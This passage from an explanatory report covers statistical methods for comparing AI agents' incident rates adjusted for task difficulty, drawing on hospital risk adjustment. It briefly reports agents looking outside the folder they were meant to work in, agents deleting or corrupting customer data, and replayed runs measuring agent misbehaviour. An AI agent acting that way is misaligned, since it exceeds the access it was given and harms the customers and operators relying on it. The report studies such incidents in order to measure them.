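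This doesn't invalidate Ge and colleagues' result, because they compared their predictor with a baseline that already accounted for the agents' abilities. But readers should compare the predictor's AUC of 0.841 with the baseline's 0.718, not with the 0.5 expected from chance. The distinction is essential for risk adjustment because an operator comparing agents needs the part of the prediction that is based on the tasks, and a high AUC can come entirely from the part based on the agents.

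### Ranking tasks by difficulty

Krsteski and Meyer therefore used the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty within each benchmark, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task without attempting it. They then ran small open models on this text and measured the models' uncertainty about each next word as the entropy −Σ p log p over the possible words. They assumed that text about an unfamiliar or intricate problem is harder to predict.

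| Information used | Known benchmarks | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task's text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Uncertainty of one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The combined predictor used five models' uncertainty, how they disagreed with each other, and facts about the task and benchmark. The researchers estimate that it needs about a twenty-fifth as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as running each task ten times.

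A correlation of 0.399 is useful for choosing which tasks to put in a test, but weak for deciding whether a task's difficulty excuses an agent's incidents. A firm's own work counts as a new benchmark until the firm has collected results on it, and the accuracy of predictions varies widely between new benchmarks. In a further comparison of statistical methods, the same kind of regression averaged 0.277 on new benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.259 between them. The predicted order was therefore probably little better than random on some kinds of work.

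### Impossible and memorised tasks

Large prediction errors can be informative. Krsteski and Meyer subtract predicted difficulty from fitted difficulty, with both measured in standard deviations within the benchmark. A large positive residual means that agents found the task much harder than predicted, perhaps because it was impossible, and a large negative one means that they found it much easier, perhaps because the solution was in their training data.

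They give two examples from an audit by OpenAI, which had found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. One Django task lacked information that an agent needed to solve it, and agents solved it 9% of the time. Its predicted difficulty was 0.05 and its fitted difficulty was 1.46, a residual of +1.41. The other task, which OpenAI discussed as a case of memorisation, had a residual of −0.56 and a success rate of 72%.

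Both residuals have the expected sign, but neither is unusually large. If predictions correlate with difficulty at about 0.4, residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.9, so roughly one task in 16 would be at least 1.41 above its prediction and more than a quarter would be at least 0.56 below. An operator can use residuals to choose which tasks to inspect first, but a person still has to inspect them. A task attempted only once has no fitted difficulty to compare with its prediction, so in deployment the operator would have to look for repositories or customers whose tasks fail far more often than predicted, whichever agent does them.

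### Estimating time in advance

An operator could instead get an estimate of how long the task would take a person. Anthropic tested such estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded both a forecast and the time they spent. The developers' forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the actual times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw only each task's title and description, reached 0.44. The developers did much better on the logarithm of time, which METR's curve uses (0.67 against 0.46).

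Claude's estimates were too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. Liu and colleagues found the same compressed range when they asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate times for SWE-bench Verified tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the two models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Compression alone does little harm if the operator uses the same compressed estimates to work out how failure rates change with task time. But if the operator uses a slope for that relationship that someone else estimated from measured times, the adjustment makes too little allowance for the difficulty of long tasks.

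Experts also misjudge long tasks. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a financial modelling benchmark, a finance professional expected tasks to take 8 to 16 hours, averaging 12.5. The tasks took analysts 6.5 to 35 hours, averaging more than 18. Part of the excess came from preparing slides and following the marking scheme, which lengthened the work without making the modelling harder.

In a note on the assumptions behind its time horizons, METR (2026) compared its advance estimates of task times with measured times and found that 80% were within a factor of about four. On METR's slope for software tasks, a fourfold error would give a prediction of 77% or 23% when the actual chance of success is 50%.

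Asking an agent to predict its own running time is no better. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), GPT-5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual times but were typically four to six times too long. Forecasts from two small open models had no significant correlation with the actual times.

A model can judge a task's difficulty from the transcript after the work is finished. In a study of time savings from coding agents, METR (2026) had GPT-5 do this, and its estimates correlated at 0.83 with people's on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of their accuracy, because the comparison used only 34 estimates by people and no measured times. The method also can't be used for risk adjustment as it stands. METR wanted to value finished work, so it told GPT-5 to count failed work as zero minutes, which would make every failure look like the easiest possible task. Even without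 that rule, the estimates would depend on how the agent had worked, as step counts do.

### What a wrong label does to A and B

Any of these methods will put some tasks in the wrong group. Suppose the labels "easy" and "hard" are wrong for a random 20% of A's and B's tasks. Of A's 900 easy tasks, 180 now count as hard, and 20 of its 100 hard tasks count as easy. The agents do exactly the same work as before, with the same 47 and 124 failures. On average, the log would show:

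| Label | A: attempted | A: failures | A: rate | B: attempted | B: failures | B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" | 740 | 25.6 | 3.5% | 320 | 27.2 | 8.5% |
| "Hard" | 260 | 21.4 | 8.2% | 680 | 96.8 | 14.2% |

B is better at both kinds of work, but the labels now make it look worse at both. Half of B's tasks labelled easy are really hard (160 of 320), compared with 3% of A's (20 of 740). Of the tasks labelled hard, 69% of A's are really easy, compared with 6% of B's. The labeller has the same error rate for both agents, but B has more hard tasks to mislabel as easy, and A has more easy tasks to mislabel as hard.

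If A and B together form the reference pool, the average failure rate is 52.8 / 1,060 = 4.981% on "easy" tasks and 118.2 / 940 = 12.574% on "hard" ones. The expected failures and O/E ratios are then

A: expected = 740 × 4.981% + 260 × 12.574% = 69.6, O/E = 47 / 69.6 = 0.68

B: expected = 320 × 4.981% + 680 × 12.574% = 101.4, O/E = 124 / 101.4 = 1.22

The ratios would be 1.15 for A and 0.95 for B with correct labels, and 0.55 and 1.45 with no adjustment. Adjusting with the faulty labels removes only part of the unfairness to B, and the part left over is called residual confounding. A reader who sees the word "adjusted" may assume that difficulty has been fully accounted for and blame B for the remaining effect of difficulty.

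Far fewer errors than this would reverse the verdict. With 3.5% of labels wrong, both agents' O/E ratios are about 1.00, and with 5% wrong, B looks worse in both groups. A and B are an extreme case, because their abilities are similar but their assignments are very different. But 20% is an optimistic error rate for a prediction. If an operator split tasks at the median of a predictor with a rank correlation of 0.399, about 36% of tasks would be in the wrong half, assuming predicted and true difficulty follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.225, 42% would be in the wrong half, compared with 50% for guessing. An error rate of 20% would require a correlation of about 0.8.

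### Checking and correcting the labels

An operator can find out how accurate the difficulty labels are by checking a random sample. The best check is to have several reference agents repeat each sampled task from its starting files. If that isn't possible, an expert can judge the difficulty, preferably without knowing which agent did the task or whether the agent failed. The sample should include enough of each agent's work to show whether the labels are equally reliable for both agents.

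Once the error rate is known, the operator can correct the totals without relabelling every task. If a share e of each kind of task has the wrong label, then out of N tasks with H truly hard ones, the number labelled hard is

L = (1 − e)H + e(N − H), so H = (L − eN) / (1 − 2e)

For A, this gives (260 − 200) / 0.6 = 100 hard tasks. The same formula applied to failures gives (21.4 − 0.2 × 47) / 0.6 = 20 failures on those tasks, a rate of 20%. For B, it gives 800 hard tasks and 120 failures, a rate of 15%. The corrected figures match the first table exactly, and B is again the better agent.

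In practice, the formula is less reliable because e is an estimate. A check of 250 tasks would typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points. If the estimate were 17.5% instead of the true 20%, the corrected O/E ratios would be 0.99 for A and 1.00 for B, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the agents were equally good. The formula also assumes that labels are wrong equally often for both agents and for failed and successful tasks, which won't hold if someone deliberately mislabels tasks.

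Estimates of duration need a different correction, because they can be wrong by any amount. METR's note on its assumptions uses a method called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". The analyst adds extra random error to the task lengths, repeats the analysis and records how the result shifts as the error grows. Extending this trend backwards gives an estimate of the result with no error. METR fitted

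horizon with added error / observed horizon = exp(βλ)

where λ = 1 means adding as much error as the data already contain, and β here is the rate at which the horizon shifts. Setting λ to −1 then removes the original error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. But the trend was very noisy. When METR added about as much error as it thought was already there, the horizon changed by anything from nothing to an increase of 150%, so METR treats the corrected figure as a rough guide to the size of the problem. SIMEX also works only if the analyst knows roughly how large the original errors are, which again requires a sample of tasks with measured times.

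### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Some differences in difficulty will never appear in a log, such as how vaguely a customer writes. An operator can't correct for these, but can calculate how large one would have to be to explain a result. Suppose some hidden feature makes a task R times as likely to fail, and is K times as common in one agent's work as in the other's. The most it can inflate the ratio of their failure rates is

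R × K / (R + K − 1)

In 2017, Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed reporting the E-value, which is the value at which R and K, if equal, would just account for an observed ratio. For a ratio r above 1, the E-value is r + √(r(r − 1)).

With the faulty labels, B's O/E ratio is 1.22 and A's is 0.68, so B's is about 1.8 times A's. Treating this as a ratio of failure rates gives an E-value of 3.0. A hidden feature that tripled the risk of failure and was three times as common in B's work could explain all of B's apparent disadvantage. Whether such a feature is plausible depends on the work. OpenAI's agents failed about 3.6 times as often at writing code to serve models as at monitoring training runs, so a log that put two such kinds of task under one label could easily hide a difference that large. In the example, the hidden feature is true difficulty. Within the "easy" group, hard tasks are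 about 18 times as common in B's work as in A's, and they fail around seven times as often as the truly easy ones.

A conclusion with a high E-value can still be false. With correct labels, A's O/E ratio is 1.2 times B's, and the E-value is only 1.7. The false finding that B is worse has a higher E-value than the true finding that B is better, because the faulty adjustment left a larger gap between the agents. The operator still has to judge from the work itself how large a hidden difference is likely to be.

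## How is an adjusted incident rate for agents computed?

Once every task has a difficulty label, calculating an agent's O/E ratio takes a few lines of arithmetic. Most mistakes come from decisions around the arithmetic, such as what counts as an incident and whose results set the expected rate. A monitoring team could work in this order:

1. Define an incident and its levels of severity.
2. Fix the unit of exposure.
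3. Record each task's difficulty before anyone assigns it to an agent.
4. Estimate expected incident rates from a reference pool.
5. Check that the agents' tasks overlap in difficulty.
6. Divide observed incidents by expected ones and calculate an interval.
7. Shrink the ratios of agents with little data.
8. Plot observed and expected incidents separately over time.

### What counts as an incident

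*CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare workflows, sorted 5,886 failed attempts by cause. Only 1.0% were real faults in the test environment, such as a crashed network, after the paper reclassified timeouts and cascades of failed tool calls as agent failures. Agents that timed out or got stuck accounted for 15.6% of failures, and errors in using tools for another 10.7%. A team that dismissed both groups as infrastructure trouble would excuse about a quarter of the failures.

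An agent includes its scaffold, so a tool call that the scaffold handles badly should count against the agent. If an outage would have stopped any agent, the team should remove the affected tasks from both the observed and the expected counts. The team should write these rules down before seeing any results.

Each severity level needs its own ratio, because difficulty may affect minor failures and serious harm differently, and some incidents may warrant no allowance for difficulty. Reviewers should also check the same percentage of every agent's tasks, chosen at random whether or not anyone complained about them, and ideally without knowing which agent did them.

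### Tasks, hours or steps?

Miles worked well as a unit for cars. The equivalent for agents would be hours of work or steps taken, which would be a fair unit if the risk per hour were constant. The chance of getting through t hours without an incident would then be exp(−λt), where λ is the incident rate per hour, and one six-hour task would carry the same risk as six one-hour tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's time-horizon curves can't support the conclusion some analysts have drawn from them, that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, because the curves mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant risk of 1% per minute and half a constant 5%. Agents would complete 75.6% of ten-minute tasks, which implies an average risk of 2.8% per minute, and 29.9% of hour-long tasks, which implies 2.0%. The average falls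 with task length even though the risk is constant within every task. By Zhao's analysis, curves like METR's are equally compatible with a risk that rises within each task.

Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models, on an artificial task in which a program could check every step. When the models had to do twice as many steps, they were less accurate every time on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of this drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Real work may differ, but these results suggest that a step, unlike a mile, isn't a fixed amount of exposure, so an agent with long tasks could make more errors per step than an equally good agent with short ones.

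The task is therefore the safer unit, and its length, estimated in advance, counts as part of its difficulty. The team still needs a rule for where one task ends. If every retry counted as a new task, an agent that needed three attempts at a task would add three to its denominator instead of one.

### Recording difficulty before assignment

*Risk-Adjusted Mortality* (Shine, 2012) describes hospital records that don't separate the illnesses a patient arrived with from complications that arose in hospital. If a hospital causes an infection and the risk model treats it as a prior illness, the patient's expected risk of death goes up and the hospital's ratio of actual to expected deaths improves. Medicare now requires hospitals to mark which conditions were present on admission, though Shine reports that they don't always do so.

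For agents, the equivalent is a time-stamped record that nobody can edit after assignment. It might include the user's request, the kind of work, the state of the code, the predicted length and the past incident rate for that user or repository. The team shouldn't choose these variables just by how well they predict incidents. Shine notes that a diagnosis such as cardiac arrest makes a risk model look more accurate because it comes close to recording the death.

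An early time stamp doesn't help if the agent has been working in the same repository for months. Today's bug may be hard because of tangled code that agent A wrote in March. The team can limit this problem by rating difficulty from the repository as it was before A started working there, but the rating will then ignore later changes that A didn't cause.

### Expected incidents for A and B

Now treat the counts in the first table as a real log, in which chance plays a part. Together the two agents failed on 31 of 1,100 easy tasks (2.82%) and 140 of 900 hard ones (15.56%). With these as the expected rates:

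A: expected = 900 × 2.82% + 100 × 15.56% = 40.9, O/E = 47 / 40.9 = 1.15

B: expected = 200 × 2.82% + 800 × 15.56% = 130.1, O/E = 124 / 130.1 = 0.95

With many difficulty variables, a logistic regression on the pooled tasks would replace the two rates. Nicholl and colleagues note that a regression that includes every interaction between the variables gives the same expected counts as a table like this one.

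Two agents make a poor reference pool. A did 82% of the easy tasks and B did 89% of the hard ones, so each agent is mostly compared with itself. The pool also makes hard tasks look easier than they are, because the better agent did most of them. Other ways of setting the expected rates from the same data give different ratios:

| Source of expected rates | A: expected | A: O/E | B: expected | B: O/E |
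|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks pooled | 40.9 | 1.15 | 130.1 | 0.95 |
| Plain average of the two agents' rates | 40.0 | 1.18 | 145.0 | 0.86 |
| The other agent's rates | 33.0 | 1.42 | 166.0 | 0.75 |

B does better each time, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the reference. A better pool would contain many other agents, each supplying only a small share of any kind of task. The team should also keep the pool's rates fixed for a stated period, or adding a new agent would change all the scores.

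### How wide is the interval?

If incidents are independent, A's count of 47 has a 95% interval of about 34.5 to 62.5. Dividing by the expected count of 40.9 gives an interval of 0.84 to 1.53 for A's ratio. B's interval is 0.79 to 1.14. Both include 1, so neither agent is clearly different from average. The two ratios aren't separate evidence, because when two agents make up the whole pool, A's 6.1 incidents above expectation must be matched by 6.1 below for B.

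These intervals treat the expected count as exact, which can make them much too narrow when the pool is small. For example, A's ratio based on B's rates is 1.42, with an interval of 1.05 to 1.89. Allowing for the uncertainty in B's rates widens the interval to about 0.8 to 2.6, so A may not be worse than B. The uncertainty is large because more than half of A's 33 expected failures come from B's rate on easy tasks, which is based on four failures.

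Incidents also come in clusters. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, gave 200 agents the same 18 tasks and recorded how often they looked outside the folder they were meant to work in. This happened in 641 of the 3,600 runs, all of them by the same 72 agents. In a firm's log, incidents are more likely to cluster by user, by repository or in weeks when a tool was broken. The team can allow for clustering by user or repository by recalculating the ratio many times on random samples of whole users or repositories, drawn with replacement, and taking the range that contains 95% of the results.

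### Do the agents' tasks overlap?

An O/E ratio compares an agent's incident rate with the rate expected of the average agent on the same tasks. In *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, Shahian and Normand (2008) found that each Massachusetts hospital's case mix overlapped enough with the combined case mix of the other hospitals to justify this kind of comparison. But some pairs of hospitals had too little in common to compare. They advise against using risk-adjusted results to compare two hospitals directly unless their case mixes overlap reasonably well.

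A team can check this by estimating each task's propensity score, which is the probability, given the facts recorded before assignment, that the task would go to B. Here it is 18% for easy tasks and 89% for hard ones, so both agents have done some of each. If A had never done a hard task, its failure rate on hard tasks would be unknown. A regression would still produce a figure by assuming that A falls as far behind on hard tasks as on easy ones, but the log would contain no data to test that assumption. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) lists the requirement that both agents do some of each kind of task, called positivity, among the assumptions behind such comparisons. If only one agent does certain kinds of task, the team can drop those tasks and state that the comparison covers only the rest.

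Since A and B do overlap, the team can compare them on a common mix. Of their 2,000 tasks, 55% were easy:

A: 0.55 × 3% + 0.45 × 20% = 10.65%

B: 0.55 × 2% + 0.45 × 15% = 7.85%

In the raw totals, B's failure rate was 7.7 percentage points higher than A's. On the common mix it is 2.8 points lower, so case mix accounts for the entire raw gap. However, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −1.1 to 6.7 points, so the data are not yet enough to conclude that B is better. The raw gap is about six times its standard error, so it would have passed a test of statistical significance, but such a test doesn't adjust for case mix.

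If the true lead is 2.8 points and assignments stay as they are, each agent needs about 4,000 tasks in total to give the team an 80% chance that its interval will exclude zero. Because the two agents' assignments overlap poorly, about four-fifths of the uncertainty, measured as variance, comes from A's 100 hard tasks. Giving A about 1,050 more hard tasks would therefore help as much as giving each agent 3,000 more of its usual tasks.

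### Shrinkage and tracking

Suppose agents' true ratios have a spread of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. The formula used for hospitals then shrinks A's ratio from 1.15 to 1.09 and moves B's from 0.95 to 0.96. The 0.2 is an assumption, since the spread among agents in general can't be estimated from two agents. A team with few agents should probably report the unshrunk ratios with their intervals, and shrink them only when it has enough agents to estimate the spread.

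Plotting observed and expected incidents as separate lines would have caught the update in the first section that made A worse while its raw failure rate fell. With the pooled rates held fixed:

expected = 975 × 2.82% + 25 × 15.56% = 31.4, O/E = 45 / 31.4 = 1.43

Observed failures fell by 2 while expected failures fell by 9.5. The interval for the new ratio, 1.05 to 1.92, excludes 1. The ratio alone would show that something had changed, but the separate lines for observed and expected failures also show that the work became easier and failures fell less than expected. At the Shropshire hospital trust, similar lines pointed instead to a change in record-keeping.

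To detect problems sooner, the team can keep a running total for each agent, adding 1 − p when a task goes wrong and subtracting p when it doesn't, where p is the task's expected risk. An average agent's total fluctuates around zero. Agent A's total would have risen by about 14 over those 1,000 tasks.

### What must not be adjusted for

The number of steps, retries or tokens in a run depends partly on the agent, so it doesn't measure only the difficulty of the task. Teams may be tempted to use these counts anyway, because they have far more data about a run than about the task that started it.

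Suppose that on hard tasks, runs longer than 50 steps fail 30% of the time and shorter runs 5% of the time, whichever agent is working. A goes past 50 steps on 60% of its hard tasks, because it often heads down the wrong path, and B on only 40%. Their failure rates are then

A: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%

B: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

These are the rates in the first table. If the team adjusts for run length, each agent has exactly as many failures as expected, so both ratios are 1.00 and B's advantage on hard tasks disappears. This happens because getting lost makes A's runs longer, and the adjustment treats the extra length as task difficulty.

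*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) explains that controlling for a mediator, an intermediate step through which one thing affects another, blocks the effect the analyst wants to measure. Controlling for a consequence of the mediator, such as the token bill for a long run, blocks part of that effect. It also explains that controlling for a consequence of the outcome causes bias, which rules out adjusting for the number of messages a user sends after something has gone wrong.

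In April 2026, Mehtiyev and Assunção published an analysis of 9,374 coding runs that shows how ambiguous run length is. Longer runs failed more often overall, but when the researchers compared runs on the same task, successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Among six agents they compared closely, the strong ones spent 35% to 37% of their steps testing their work, whether the repair was small or large, while the weak ones spent 12% to 19%. A risk model fitted to all the runs would therefore assign extra expected incidents to a slow agent whether it was being careful or was lost.

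A firm choosing between scaffolds should adjust for the underlying language model by holding it fixed, but a firm choosing between whole agents shouldn't, because the model is part of the agent. In the same study, changing the model inside one scaffold moved the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points, while changing the scaffold around Claude 4 Sonnet moved it by 3.8 points.

Adjusting for a fact can increase bias even if the fact was recorded before the task was assigned. Suppose a firm sends tasks to agent A or B mostly according to which office they come from, and the offices' work is equally hard. Adjusting for the office removes the variation in assignment that is unrelated to difficulty, so the comparison depends on the few tasks that someone redirected by hand, perhaps because they looked difficult. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification. The team should adjust for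 facts that affect how likely a task is to go wrong, and leave out those that affect only which agent gets it.

### Assigning tasks at random

Randomly assigning some tasks avoids most of these problems, because the agents' tasks then differ only by chance, even in ways nobody recorded. If the team sorts tasks by difficulty first and randomises within each group, about 1,600 tasks per agent would give the 80% chance of detecting B's lead. A firm with 2,000 tasks a month could reach that number for both agents in eight months by randomising a fifth of its tasks, and could assign the rest as it liked. It can leave tasks that it would never trust to one of the agents out of the randomisation, though the result won't then apply to those tasks.

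Google has done this on a large scale. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a blind test in September 2025 that assigned 29,000 users either to Gemini or to a version trained further on Google's own engineering data. Over seven working days, the share of suggested lines that developers accepted was 4.5% higher with the customised version. The acceptance rate doesn't measure incidents, though, and the test was too short to reveal slow or rare harm. Some users assigned to the standard model tried to get around the experiment and get the customised version back, so a fair analysis has to count each user under the original assignment, as in the experiment with teachers.

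Assigning whole users, as Google did, is simpler than assigning single tasks and avoids confusing people with a different agent every hour. It also takes more data, because one user's tasks resemble each other. The number of tasks needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per user and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. With 20 tasks each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the 1,600 tasks per agent become about 3,100.

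### Replaying the same tasks

If both agents do the same tasks from the same starting files, their tasks can't differ in difficulty. Only the tasks on which one agent succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose that out of every 1,000 shared tasks, both agents fail on 50, only A fails on 56.5, and only B fails on 28.5, which matches their rates on the common mix. About 850 shared tasks would then be enough to detect the difference between them. Each task has to be run twice, but most firms can replay old tasks at night without affecting users.

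The hard part is recreating the conditions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a system that removes the old model's last response from past conversations and has a new model write a replacement. Across several releases, the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and occasionally by about 10 times more than that. On the common mix, A fails only 1.36 times as often as B, so errors of this size could hide the difference unless they affected both agents equally.

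OpenAI also replayed 120,000 of its employees' agent runs. Repeating the agents' actions on live systems would be dangerous, so a second language model simulated the tools' responses. This model had access to the original run, the repository and a database of past tool responses, and a classifier could hardly tell the resulting runs from real ones. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. Any team can do the same check by replaying an agent's tasks with that agent before using replays to compare two agents.

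A conversation replayed from partway through also reflects what the first agent did. If A misunderstood the request and the user spent three messages correcting it, B starts with those corrections. Replaying from the user's first message avoids this, but then someone has to simulate the user's replies.

### Comparing within one user or repository

A team that can neither randomise nor replay can compare agents that worked in the same place, such as the same code repository. Pinna and colleagues compared five coding agents within each type of task, using 7,156 proposed code changes. On bug fixes, project maintainers accepted 83.0% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex and 45.6% of those from Devin. But the agents worked in different repositories, and the analysis didn't adjust for some maintainers being stricter than others. Only 6 of the 64 comparisons between pairs of agents were statistically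 significant after correcting for the number of tests, and Pinna and colleagues warn that differences between repositories could have inflated even those.

Comparing agents inside each repository r and then averaging removes this problem:

difference = Σ w_r × (A's rate in r − B's rate in r) / Σ w_r, where w_r = n_A × n_B / (n_A + n_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of tasks the two agents did in that repository. A repository where only one agent worked has a weight of zero, so a large log may contain little usable evidence. The team still has to adjust for differences in difficulty within each repository.

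### Following agents as a cohort

Jiang and Colditz, who work in public health, borrowed their design from studies that follow thousands of people for years to see who falls ill. In their second experiment, published with the first in November 2026, 106 agents, built on nine models, each did the same 20 data-analysis tasks in the same order. Jiang and Colditz measured how long each agent had worked by the number of tasks it had completed, because models work at different speeds. The agents gave a wrong answer or none in 631 of the 2,120 tasks (30%).

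Jiang and Colditz tested whether agents that look at their data before choosing a method make fewer mistakes. They used each agent's checking on earlier tasks to predict its result on the next one, so a mistake couldn't influence the measure of checking that predicted it. After adjustment for the model and the task, the odds of a wrong or missing answer were 18% lower for each additional standard deviation of checking (odds ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.67 to 0.98). For an agent that gives such answers 30% of the time, that would be a fall to about 26%.

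The design deals well with case mix because every agent did the same work, but it can't show that checking prevents mistakes. Nobody told the agents how much to check, and whatever made an agent check more, such as the notes it had kept from earlier tasks, could also have made it more accurate. The interval also comes close to 1. The result doesn't rank the models, because the analysis adjusted for them. The frequencies come from a sandbox and may not hold in real offices. A firm comparing agents shouldn't adjust for checking, because checking is the agent's own behaviour and an agent that avoids mistakes that way deserves the credit.

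When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If the model and the task made no difference, a 30% error rate would produce disagreement in about 42% of pairs. So roughly 45% of the variation in results remained after fixing both the model and the task. The study's data don't show how much of this was lasting differences between the agents and how much was luck. Either way, one run of each task is weak evidence about a single agent.

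### Very rare incidents

Suppose A's logs contain no severe incidents, such as deleting a customer's data, and B's contain two. There is no evidence in the logs that difficulty affects severe incidents, and two are far too few to estimate its effect, so each agent has one expected incident. B's ratio is 2.0, with an interval of 0.24 to 7.2. Even if the agents were equally safe, there would be a one-in-four chance that both incidents were B's.

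A's zero incidents are also weak evidence. An agent expected to have μ incidents has none with probability exp(−μ), which is 5% when μ is 3.0. After n tasks without an incident, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, or 0.3% for A. The upper limit for the O/E ratio is 3.0/E, so a record of no incidents shows that an agent is better than average only if the average agent would have had more than three. At an average rate of one incident per 1,000 tasks, that requires more than 3,000 tasks.

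The earlier shrinkage formula fails at zero, because zero has no logarithm. A common alternative is

shrunk ratio = (O + a) / (E + a)

where a is 1 divided by the variance of agents' true ratios. If those ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, a is 4, and the estimates are 4/5 = 0.8 for A and 6/5 = 1.2 for B. Both stay close to 1, as they should on so little evidence.

The team can get more incidents to work with by pooling several months, several versions of one agent, or near-misses with actual harm. Each choice assumes that the pooled months, versions or types of incident are similar, and they may not be. An update can suddenly change an agent's behaviour, and an agent with many near-misses may be one that stops before it causes harm.

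Replays eventually run out of data as well. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For anything rarer, a team can split the rate into two parts that are easier to measure:

incidents per task = chance that a task offers the opportunity × chance that the agent takes it

The log can show how often a task gives an agent both permission to delete data and an ambiguous request to tidy up, and deliberate tests can show what the agent does in that situation. If the situation occurs in one task in 2,000 and A deletes the wrong data in 4 of 100 tests, its estimated rate is one in 50,000 tasks. With only 100 tests, A's chance of deleting the wrong data in that situation could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, so the true rate could be between one in 200,000 and one in 20,000, provided that A behaves in tests as it does at work.

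## When should difficulty not count as an excuse?

Agent B's O/E ratio of 0.95 is slightly better than average. But B still fails at 15% of its hard tasks, and the difficulty of a task doesn't reduce the harm to a customer whose records B has corrupted. Whether operators should adjust for difficulty depends on the decision they are making.

| Question | Number needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
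| Which agent is better at the same work? | Adjusted rate | A 10.65%, B 7.85% on the common mix |
| How much harm reaches people? | Raw rate and total | 171 failures in 2,000 tasks (8.6%) |
| Which work should agents do? | Rate at each level of difficulty | B 2% on easy tasks, 15% on hard ones |

The amount of harm depends on the total number of failures as well as the failure rate. If a firm halves its agents' failure rate but gives them four times as many tasks, twice as many tasks will go wrong.

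### Better than average but unfit for the work

Suppose each task that an agent completes saves the firm $100, and each failure costs $1,000 to put right. The average result of giving B a task is then

easy: 0.98 × $100 − 0.02 × $1,000 = +$78

hard: 0.85 × $100 − 0.15 × $1,000 = −$65

On hard tasks alone, B's O/E ratio is 120 / 124.4 = 0.96, yet the firm loses $65 on each hard task it gives B. With A it would lose $120. The firm should give hard tasks to neither agent until it finds another that fails at fewer than about 9% of them, the break-even rate. The O/E ratio doesn't show this because it compares B only with other agents, all of which may be too unreliable for the work.

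The acceptable failure rate also depends on whether anyone checks the results. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. In the example, if a $20 check of each result cut the cost of a failure to $200, the firm would gain $35 from each hard task it gave B.

### Should hospitals get an allowance for treating the poor?

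American hospitals have long disputed whether measures of healthcare quality should be adjusted for patients' poverty. Poor patients tend to have worse outcomes, partly for reasons outside a hospital's control, such as bad housing or having nobody to help at home. *Risk Adjustment for Socioeconomic Status or Other Sociodemographic Factors* (2014) sets out both sides. It was published by the National Quality Forum, which endorses such measures and had until then opposed adjusting them for poverty.

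Supporters of adjusting for patients' poverty argued that failing to do so punishes hospitals for treating poor people. In the first year of Medicare's penalties for readmissions, hospitals that serve many poor patients were more than twice as likely as others to receive high penalties. These penalties take money from hospitals that often have little, and give every hospital a reason to avoid poor patients.

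Opponents replied that poor patients may do worse because they get worse care, for instance from biased staff or underfunded hospitals. Adjustment would then build the worse care into the expected rate, and a hospital could score as average while failing its poorest patients. Opponents also feared that hospitals would have less reason to provide interpreters or follow up with patients after discharge. The Forum's expert panel found no evidence for or against this.

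Most of the panel thought that failing to adjust would do more harm than adjusting. They recommended adjusting for poverty when comparing hospitals if there is a plausible reason why poverty would affect the outcome and evidence that it does. They also wanted results broken down by social group, with no adjustment for poverty, because a single score, adjusted or not, can't show a gap between rich and poor patients. But they opposed adjusting measures of steps that are mainly under the hospital's control, such as giving the right antibiotic before surgery, because a patient's poverty doesn't stop the hospital from doing that.

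Experts still disagree about whether to adjust quality measures for social risk. According to *Adjustment for Social Risk Factors in a Measure of Clinician Quality*, Nerenz and others proposed in 2021 adjusting by default when there are valid arguments on both sides, while Jaffery and Safran argued that outcome measures should never be adjusted for social risk and that payments should change instead.

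### Medicare's peer groups

Medicare's readmissions programme now does something close to what Jaffery and Safran suggested. Since October 2012, it has cut payments by up to 3% for hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days. For each of several conditions, it calculates a ratio of predicted to expected readmissions, much like Medicare's ratio for deaths. At first, any ratio above 1.0 counted against a hospital. A 2016 law required Medicare to compare hospitals with similar shares of poor patients. Since the 2019 financial year, Medicare has sorted hospitals into five groups by the share of their Medicare stays that are by patients who also qualify for full Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The ratios themselves are still not adjusted for poverty, but a ratio now counts against a hospital only if it is above the median for its group.

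McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty*, applied both rules to the same data from 3,173 hospitals, using four conditions:

| Hospitals | Penalised under the old rule | Penalised under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the most poor patients | 91.6% | 77.6% |
| All others | 75.9% | 74.4% |
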